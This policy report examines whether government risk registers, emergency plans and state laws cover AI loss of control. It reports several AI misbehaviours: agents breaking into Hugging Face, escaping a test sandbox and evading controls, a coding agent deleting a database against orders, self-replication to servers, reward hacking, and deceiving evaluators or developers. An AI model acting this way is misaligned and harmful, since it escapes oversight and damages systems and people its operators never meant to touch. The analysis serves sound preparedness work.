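# AI loss of control in government emergency plans

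## What loss of control means and how governments plan for emergencies

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early days of computing. It now also concerns the officials who prepare for national emergencies, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can do damage nobody asked for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online.

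Governments keep written plans for floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. Where these plans mention AI, they mostly cover people misusing it or systems breaking. People disagree about whether governments should also plan for an AI system that no one controls. The debate is hard to follow without knowing what "loss of control" means and what an emergency plan contains.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition above, with technical advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. The definition binds no government, and it sets a high bar. A chatbot that ignores an instruction but stops when the user closes the window falls far short of it. Loss of control would require a system with abilities strong enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the access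 to do harm. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, at levels too low to cause loss of control. They also found that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior or that systems will never develop the necessary abilities.

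### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI, for example when a criminal uses a model to write code for a cyberattack. Malfunction is harm from an AI system that fails at its task, for example when a lawyer's AI tool cites court cases that do not exist. Loss of control differs from misuse because no one is directing the system, and from malfunction because no one can stop the system.

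Loss of control overlaps with malfunction and misuse more than the examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside invented citations and buggy code. A narrower sense of malfunction that excludes loss of control is more useful for reading emergency plans, because the response to a broken tool (switch it off and go back to the manual process) assumes that it can be switched off. Misuse can also become loss of control if a person builds or instructs an AI system to escape human control and then cannot regain control of it.

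An event in which an AI system takes harmful actions nobody instructed, and people then contain it, is a precursor incident and falls short of a loss of control. Precursor incidents matter to planners as near misses do in aviation, but handling one does not count as handling a loss of control.

Misalignment is the usual explanation of how a system could come to work against the people running it. It is a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in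 the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Autonomous replication is an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running without human help. It matters for emergency response because unplugging one machine does not stop a system that has copies on others. The evidence available to Bengio and colleagues in early 2026 was mixed. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably get through steps such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

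### Why definitions vary

Official texts define "loss of control" differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, the European wording already covers incidents that happen today, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In one such incident, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the model, but the incident did not call for an emergency response.

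Definitions also differ over how capable the AI has to be and whether control could be regained. Some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, and others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether control would count as lost if it could be regained at very high cost. The 2026 edition included such cases with the wording "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) kept the older phrase and also applied it to passive cases, in which people gradually cede control to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues set those cases aside. Emergency planners would probably have to do the same, since a slow handover has no moment at which anyone could declare an emergency.

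According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), much of the literature never defines control. The paper also argues that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. If that is right, a plan that covers only an AI system taking charge of a power grid would miss an AI system that leaves the grid's operators unable to run it.

Stix and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute over wording by looking at the scenarios writers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and picked out passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 described an outcome specific enough for the researchers to estimate its cost in money. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in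 an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

They then placed the 12 on a chart by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using estimated economic damage to measure both. They took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, which was $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They derived three degrees from this.

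| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | 0 | A coding agent deletes a database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, containable at possibly great cost | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems until people pull it offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | 4 | Human extinction |

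The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the threshold, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover today's incidents. This is a reasonable account of how specialists use the term, but it rests on few cases and a crude measure. The chart uses the same dollar figure for a scenario's severity and its persistence, so it does not distinguish a short disaster from a long one that costs as much. Stix and colleagues also concede that extinction is easier to price than most outcomes, so the filter may be more likely to select it. They do not present the boundaries as exact.

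Still, the middle category is the useful one for emergency planning, because a response could make a difference there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reaches the same practical conclusion by splitting the 2026 definition in two. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering, but if it is impossible, only measures taken beforehand can help. The two schemes do not match exactly, since a permanent loss of control might leave people alive but powerless.

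### From risk assessment to rehearsed plan

Emergency planning follows much the same sequence for any hazard. Officials assess a risk, describe a bad but believable version of it, plan for that version, give someone the job and authority to carry out the plan, and then rehearse it. The British government publishes a good deal about each step, so its system is a convenient example.

The first product is a national risk register, a government's published list of serious risks, usually with scores for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 entries, including eight linked scenarios. Planners prepare for a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, that scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. Officials give it the top impact score, 5 out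 of 5, and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. They assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious threats over two, because these threats change faster. A loss-of-control scenario would not fit easily into either group.

For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses similar methods, officials draft a scenario first and then score it. A risk without a scenario therefore has no score, and officials cannot weigh it against scored risks when deciding what needs attention. The scoring applies to acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, which are long-term pressures that build over years, are analysed separately with a different method.

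Older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how a cross-government group assesses proposals to add a risk to the list. The group considers whether the proposed scenario has consequences that no existing risk captures, whether it is significantly more likely than existing risks with similar consequences, and what adding it would mean for contingency planning. A department proposing loss of control would presumably have to explain why the cyberattack and power-failure scenarios do not already cover it.

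The assessment informs a contingency plan, which sets out in advance who does what, and with which powers, if a given emergency occurs. In the United States, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives state and local planners a common structure. A base plan covers what applies to every emergency. Some annexes to it cover a function, and others cover what is specific to one hazard, such as an earthquake, a dam failure, a radiological release or a cyber incident. A playbook is shorter and more operational than a plan, and lists the steps responders take in one type of incident.

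Britain gives each type of emergency a lead government department, usually the one that already makes policy in the area, so the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. The lead can change partway. For major floods, the environment department runs the response and the ministry for local government runs the recovery. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) makes these departments responsible for identifying and assessing risks, and for writing and testing plans. Elsewhere, the UK government states that it plans, through the lead department, for every risk in its National Security Risk Assessment, so adding a risk to that assessment triggers the rest of the process.

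*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis management manual, applies to crises of every kind, including those nobody foresaw. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on the choice and coordinates the response itself until a lead department is confirmed. A rare event that departs far from existing planning assumptions is one of the triggers for COBR, the committee and support staff through which ministers run the most serious crises.

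However well organized a government is, its officials need legal authority to act in an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. An AI system that no person directs fits awkwardly under war or terrorism, so officials would probably have to rely on the damage to human welfare. The act also requires local bodies such as the police and the health service to assess risks and plan for them. This duty does not itself give officials the power to act, and they can order a private company to disconnect a data center only if some law allows it.

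The last step is the exercise, in which the people named in a plan act out a scenario. Until then, the plan relies largely on guesses about how people will behave. A template in UK government guidance on exercises lists two purposes, which are to rehearse staff against a reasonable worst case and to find out where the plan needs changing.

### Four questions for any official document

These steps suggest four questions to put to a register, plan or playbook.

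1. Does it name loss of control? A mention of AI is not enough, because a passage on AI-assisted hacking concerns misuse and a passage on unreliable software concerns malfunction.
2. Does it describe a scenario with likelihood and impact? Without one, planners have nothing to size their preparations against.
3. Does it assign a lead body and powers? A plan can name a department that has no authority over the companies running the AI systems.
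4. Has anyone exercised it? An exercise on a conventional cyberattack counts only in part, since it leaves out whatever is peculiar to an AI system that resists removal.

Outsiders can look for answers to these questions only in public documents. If a published register omits loss of control, the government may still have a classified plan for it. Britain's public register is based on a fuller internal assessment and leaves out some highly sensitive areas. The official list of lead departments also omits a few types of risk on national security grounds. Defence Online (2026) reported in July that the government is also revising its "War Books", classified crisis plans that it last updated in 2004.

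## How the United Kingdom and other countries list AI in their risk registers

Britain publishes its list of national risks and much of the method behind it, so outsiders can see how officials classify AI and largely work out why. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, 87 of which are standalone risks. Officials count AI among the country's long-term pressures, and their guide to the register discusses it mainly as something that makes other risks worse.

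### What the 2026 edition added

Defence Online counted seven new risks. Most are digital, but some, such as accidental damage to the gas transmission network, have little to do with computers. The UK government's guide traces one of the digital risks, "digital resilience failure", to the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Two more cover a cyberattack on data infrastructure and other disruption to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the scores for four of the new digital scenarios.

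| New scenario | What happens | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centers and steal data; restoring the information could take years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | Malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems; recovery could take months | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyberattack on policing | Police lose access to intelligence and operational data; the worst effects last days | 5–25% | Moderate |
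| Digital outage | Communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems shut down | 1% to over 25% | Moderate to catastrophic |

For the attack on data infrastructure, "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Loss of control would presumably score higher, since Stix and colleagues estimate that the least expensive scenario they priced would cost about $30 billion.

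People carry out the three cyberattacks in the table, and the outage is a malfunction. The guide describes AI as a tool attackers can use to automate cyberattacks, making them faster and reducing the skill needed. Neither its account of what changed nor its list of the most significant risks includes an AI system acting on its own. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report released the same day, has a paragraph on AI that covers jobs, social trust, deepfakes and cyberattacks.

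The new entries could still be useful in a loss-of-control emergency. If an AI system knocked out phones and payments, responders would face much the same consequences as in the outage scenario. The data center scenario is less applicable because the disaster it describes is the loss of a data center, whereas responders might need to shut down some data centers on purpose to contain a large AI model running in them.

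### AI as a chronic risk

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, discusses AI at more length. It covers 26 long-term risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and reliance on global supply chains. Officials decided that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for such systemic and enduring risks, so the AI entry has no likelihood score. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

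That entry runs to four pages and concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of it covers misuse. Criminals could use AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse, hostile groups could use it for disinformation and cyberattacks, and openly available models could help low-skilled attackers. The entry also covers biased training data that leads to unfair decisions, and attackers who tamper with that data to skew a model's outputs. Automation could eliminate jobs and shrink the tax base. In the longer term, an AI arms race between countries could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

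The entry does not include loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark in the opening definition that rapid advances may end up "outpacing safety measures", but it does not go on to describe a particular harm that could result. A diagram at the end gives examples of how AI connects to other risks. Two are acute risks, a cyberattack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and both involve someone using AI as a weapon or to design one.

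The analysis is a snapshot from mid-2025, and the government plans a new one before the next election. People in government were aware of the idea of AI loss of control. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said there was a need to scope out future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios. The House of Lords Library quotes the speech.

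### What ministers told Parliament

On 20 February 2026, the government received several written questions on AI and national security, including one about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis answered for the Cabinet Office five days later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not say whether it would. He noted that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and he referred to the Chronic Risks Analysis. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

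So at least one department has put such scenarios in writing, although the public cannot see how likely or severe it considers them. It is less clear whether anyone has to plan for them. Risks in the National Security Risk Assessment are given a lead department and are planned for, but Jarvis did not say whether anything similar happens with risks in the science department's register.

Another question was about the mechanisms that coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied mostly by describing research (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research into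 making AI systems operate according to people's goals. He said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He named no committee, plan, lead department or exercise.

A third question was about how the government had assessed the risks of advanced AI. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by citing the National Security Strategy and the institute's work on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. Written answers are short, and ministers leave classified work out of them. But if a coordinating body existed and was not secret, naming it would have been the simplest reply to the question about mechanisms.

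The UK's classified risk assessment may already include an entry on AI loss of control that the public register lacks. A document on police resilience, published by UK Parliament, describes a cyberattack on police systems as a new risk in the classified assessment that was "not yet in the public version". That risk was added to the public register in July.

By the autumn, ministers were speaking more directly. During the summer, several developers and the AI Security Institute had reported AI agents doing things their operators never intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) announced £115 million for two programs, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The statement did not give the amount for each program.

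The Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), then used the term "loss of control" openly. It applied the term to autonomous systems that evade human oversight, a less demanding definition than that of Bengio and colleagues. The government was considering whether to cover this risk in its cybersecurity legislation and how near misses should be reported. Officials were also working out how to respond to incidents with AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. On 30 November, Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI chaired by the prime minister, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

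These steps show that the government can start preparing for a risk without listing it in the public register. The directorate that runs Britain's crisis system also monitors risks and can select some for contingency planning. But the register is also written for people outside central government, including businesses and voluntary organizations, who cannot use a scenario kept in a department's private files.

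### Why the method fits loss of control badly

If a department proposed adding loss of control to the register, officials would first have to decide whether it is an acute or a chronic risk. The UK government's guide lists the evolving impact of AI as chronic, but an AI system that escaped and began disabling infrastructure would count as acute. The guide's categories would also allow loss of control to have both kinds of entry, since climate change is listed as a chronic risk while heatwaves and floods have separate acute entries.

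AI has no equivalent of the heatwave entry. Each time officials update the register, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect those risks, so AI enters the register only through risks already listed there. The department responsible for cyberattacks will describe hackers who use AI, but no department has to describe an AI system that acts on its own.

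The next choice is between the two-year window for malicious threats and the five-year window for everything else. The summer's incidents, as Narayan describes them, would be awkward to classify. The operators gave agents tasks and left them to work for hours or days. Some agents got around technical controls, and one exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Agents also reached real systems they weren't meant to touch. Nobody at the organizations running the agents intended this, so by origin it was an accident and would fall under the five-year window, but to whoever ran the affected systems it would have looked like an intrusion, which falls under the two-year window.

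These were precursor incidents at most. They all arose in testing or development, and Narayan judged that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The same question about the time window would arise for a real loss of control, and the answer could change its likelihood score. If the chance were 2 percent a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would be about 4 percent over two years and nearly 10 percent over five. Those results fall in different bands of the register's five-band likelihood scale.

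The pace of change in AI is a bigger difficulty. In tests published in May 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued, task length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. Nobody can say much about how systems would behave after five years of such growth. Malicious threats are given the shorter window because they change quickly, and the same reason applies to AI even when nobody intends harm. Letting fast-changing hazards use the two-year window would solve this part of the problem.

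Officials would then write the reasonable worst-case scenario, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. This rule limits how severe a version of each risk planners prepare for, but the register can still include improbable disasters. Its lowest likelihood band is for risks below 0.2 percent, and the guide describes a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic. For loss of control, the rule would probably exclude human extinction and leave something like the bounded cases Stix and colleagues describe, such as an AI system locking administrators out of critical systems.

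But that version looks much like a cyberattack, so officials might decide that existing risks already cover its consequences. A department could find its proposal too extreme in one form and redundant in the other. The department's best argument would probably be that the two risks need different responses even where they cause similar damage. Police can arrest a hacker, and diplomats can pressure a government that employs one. Neither option would work against an AI system that no one directs, and removing it may mean finding every copy.

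A likelihood score would be even harder to agree on. No loss of control has ever happened, so officials have no past frequency to use, and experts disagree widely. Officials do score a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, but they can base that score on earlier pandemics. A panel's estimates for loss of control might fall in every band from under 0.2 percent to over 25 percent. The register does already include one risk with a wide range, a digital outage, whose likelihood Infosecurity Magazine reported as 1 percent to over 25 percent.

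Finally, a department would have to take responsibility for the risk. The science department is the obvious candidate because it already has scenarios, but Narayan, who answered for it in March, made the September statement for the Cabinet Office. Neither the answers nor the statement named a department to lead the response to a loss of control.

### Registers in other countries

Some other national lists sort risks in similar ways, and several predate today's AI agents. *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios* (2019), from the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, groups 25 scenarios into natural events, major accidents and deliberate acts. They include cyberattacks on the financial system and on telecommunications, but none involves an AI system acting by itself. If Norwegian planners added one, they would have the same trouble as the British in classifying it by intent, because the harm would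 be neither a deliberate act nor quite an accident.

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's 2020 national risk analysis covers 44 hazards, sorted by whether they arise from nature, technology or society. A long winter power shortage and an influenza pandemic are among the largest risks. None of the 44 is an AI system outside human control. Planners could add this hazard to the Swiss categories more easily than to the British or Norwegian ones, because they could file it under technology without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

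Canada instead assesses a few hazards in depth before moving on to others. Public Safety Canada's first public report on its National Risk Profile, from 2023, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. Most hazards are missing from a list that short, so the absence of AI means little. The Norwegian and Swiss editions came out before ChatGPT, so their planners are very unlikely to have considered today's AI agents and decided to leave them out.

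## What United States emergency plans and state laws cover

The closest thing the United States has to a national risk register for extreme events comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022. The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. These federal documents deal mostly with people who misuse AI and with AI systems that fail or are attacked. State law addresses loss of control more directly. California requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but its law does not make any agency responsible for ending one.

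Applied to the federal documents, the four questions give these results.

| Document | AI harms it covers | Scenario with likelihood and impact | Lead body and powers | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Broad enough for misuse, malfunction and loss of control | None; orders an assessment | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA; no new powers except to coordinate | Due within a year of a new annex |
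| Risk assessment under the act (2024) | Misuse and malfunction at length, loss of control briefly | No score for AI | None | None |
| AI Action Plan, incident-response passage (2025) | Malfunction and attacks on AI systems | None | Several agencies; no new powers | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Misuse, mainly for cyberattacks | None | Treasury, National Security Agency and others; developers take part voluntarily | None |

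### The 2022 act and its risk assessment

The act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, gives examples of the threats it covers, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The last phrase does not mention AI, but because it covers accidents as well as misuse, it would include an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

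Congress gave the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA two main tasks. They had to work with officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies to assess these threats and list even the very unlikely ones. They also had to add an annex on catastrophic incidents to each federal interagency operational plan. Under the U.S. Code, its writers must assume that the disaster has knocked out several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments barely function and that the military is too busy to help much.

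Such an annex would be useful in a bounded loss of control, since people need water and power regardless of what cut off the supply. It would provide little guidance on the AI system itself, because the strategy Congress asked for covers basic needs, relief supplies, public alerts and help from allies, but not how to find or stop the cause. FEMA must also lead an exercise to test the strategy within one year of the annex's creation, but the act sets no deadline for creating the annex.

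*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) came from a federally funded research center that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. It treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Its examples include malfunctions, such as a military system that wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike, and misuse, such as a person using a drug-discovery model to design poisons. It gives about a page to "global human disempowerment", in which a highly capable AI system takes power and resources away from people.

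They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. They gave no probability of their own, but cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

The 30-year judgment has little support. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real, but neither forecasts what AI will be able to do by the 2050s. The judgment also already looks dated, because Bengio and colleagues reported early signs of the necessary abilities in February 2026. The act calls for a new assessment only every ten years, so the next one is due around 2033.

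The more important finding for emergency planning is that Willis and colleagues, who compared ways of reducing six risks, marked response and recovery as not applicable to AI. They reasoned that AI could lead to catastrophe along too many undefined paths for anyone to review how society might recover. This is a fair objection to planning for every form of AI takeover, but it is less convincing for the narrower cases in their own chapter, such as the failure of AI that helps run a power grid, where the damage is easy to describe. The 12 scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues estimated also suggest that some of the paths can be defined.

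The assessment also recommends that governments write plans once they have adequate evidence about a risk. By that rule, plans for AI would have to wait, because it rates the evidence on AI as poor. Its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

### Federal plans for AI incidents

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short passage on incident response. It aims to ensure that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized", which describes malfunction. The plan assigns the work to existing bodies. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help industry include AI in incident-response teams' standards and equipment, such as the kits they carry to a site. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs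 consult AI officials during an incident.

None of these steps deals with a system that resists being switched off. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists AI control as a research topic, in a different chapter from incident response. The plan also recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. In a loss of control, officials might instead need companies to agree to shut computers down at the government's request.

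By May 2026, NIST's part of the work had reached the public workshop stage. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed sorting incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. They listed "reward hacking" under malfunction, alongside invented facts and flattery that feeds a user's delusions. In reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task, which can involve breaking rules that the operators thought were secure.

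The second category would cover many precursor incidents, because its working definition includes harm from developing an AI system as well as from using it. NIST plans to write recommendations for responding to such incidents, and these are probably the most natural place for federal guidance on loss of control. But guidance written for malfunctions may rely on people being able to switch the system off.

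Federal cyber guidance starts with the first category. CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies and agencies to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. Raunak and Cihon quote its definition of such an incident as an event that jeopardizes an AI system, or a connected system or its data, "without lawful authority". Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that this definition covers cases where an AI system is the victim or target of an attack.

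The wording does not require a human attacker. An AI agent that broke into another company's AI system could qualify, since nobody would have authorized the break-in. However, Raunak and Cihon give familiar examples, such as stealing a model, corrupting its training data or compromising a supplier. Responders could use the playbook to help the victim of an AI agent's break-in, but it would help them less in dealing with the agent.

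CISA has rehearsed this kind of incident in two exercises, which it used to refine the playbook. In the first, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The second was held at Scale AI, an AI data company. RAND, rather than the government, ran an exercise closer to loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes its "robot insurgency" scenario, after which participants wanted a detailed response plan ready before any such crisis.

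The June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers an earlier stage, before a model is released. It sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework to create a license or permit requirement.

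The focus throughout is on people misusing AI. One section directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. If an agent breaks in without being instructed to, prosecutors may have no obvious defendant.

Early access could still help with loss of control, because a model that is good at hacking is also better equipped to escape from a test environment. Officials who saw such skill in advance might ask for tighter containment, though they could not require it. Their request might also come too late, since the incidents that British ministers described in September all arose in testing or development, which can be well before the 30 days begin. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, which would remove some of the ways that people or AI models could break into systems.

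The order does not say what should happen if a model escapes human control. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it did so through export controls, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Officials later responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with a set of key practices, in October 2026, and a White House task force.

### What state laws add

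California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as the third type of incident in the law.

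The clause requires an injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fall outside it unless it hurt someone. The first type, theft of or tampering with a model's weights, has the same requirement. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act ties to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one of the causes.

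Only the fourth type can cover a near miss, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the further condition that the model do so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased" catastrophic risk. The act exempts behavior in tests designed to provoke it. If an agent broke out of an ordinary test, the developer would have to decide whether it had deceived anyone and how much the risk had grown.

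Other states are following, including New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, would oversee it.

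An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could discover before any harm occurs that a company has no working way to stop one of its agents, while an incident report would reveal this only afterward.

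### From a report to a response

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that reporting an incident differs from responding to it. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also treat the two separately and define a report as a formal notice to a designated authority. Supporters of SB 53 expected reporting to lead to a response. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained that governments need the alert to intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe.

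Suppose a developer discovers that copies of its model are running on computers it does not control, and that patients have died after the copies disabled a hospital's systems. This would be a critical safety incident. The developer would normally have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that an urgent report goes to "appropriate authorities". That could mean the police, who might then hear of the incident before Cal OES does.

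Cal OES already houses the state's cybersecurity center, and every three months large developers must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Once it received a report of an incident, it could warn hospitals and utilities, bring other state agencies together, and pass the report to the governor or the federal government, but nobody could take these steps without a report.

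Stopping the copies would be much harder. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says SB 53 requires transparency and disclosure rather than restricting what models can do. The act does not let Cal OES inspect the model or order anyone to shut it down. It also does not require developers to build in a way to shut it down, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* points out. Large developers must publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so the company may have its own plan, but that plan might cover only the computers the company runs.

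The governor has broader powers. California's Emergency Services Act allows a state of emergency for dangerous conditions "such as" floods, epidemics and cyberterrorism. Because the list is open-ended, it could probably cover an AI system that was disabling hospitals. In an emergency the governor can direct state agencies and take over private property, which might include a data center. No public document shows that anyone has worked out how to use these powers against an AI system, and they apply only within California. If some copies were running in Virginia or Ireland, the state would need help from the federal government, and none of the four federal documents names an agency to lead that response.

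## What China, the European Union and Australia have written down

Chinese official documents describe loss of control more fully than British and American ones. China's AI safety framework includes a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves and try to take control from people, and its national emergency plan mentions AI. The European Union relies mainly on AI developers to manage the risk, under rules that it supervises. Australia intends to use its existing crisis arrangements. None of the three has published a plan for stopping an AI system that no one controls.

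| | Names loss of control | Scenario with likelihood and impact | Lead body and powers | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in its AI safety framework and its guidelines on AI agents | One-sentence scenario, no score | Probably the cyberspace authority; broad general emergency powers | Agencies must rehearse their emergency plans; no public record of one on loss of control |
| European Union | Yes, in its code of practice for developers | No official score; developers set their own risk tiers | The European Commission supervises developers; no named lead for an emergency | No public record |
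| Australia | Not as a hazard in its crisis framework | None | Probably the cybersecurity minister, by default | No public record |

### China's AI safety framework

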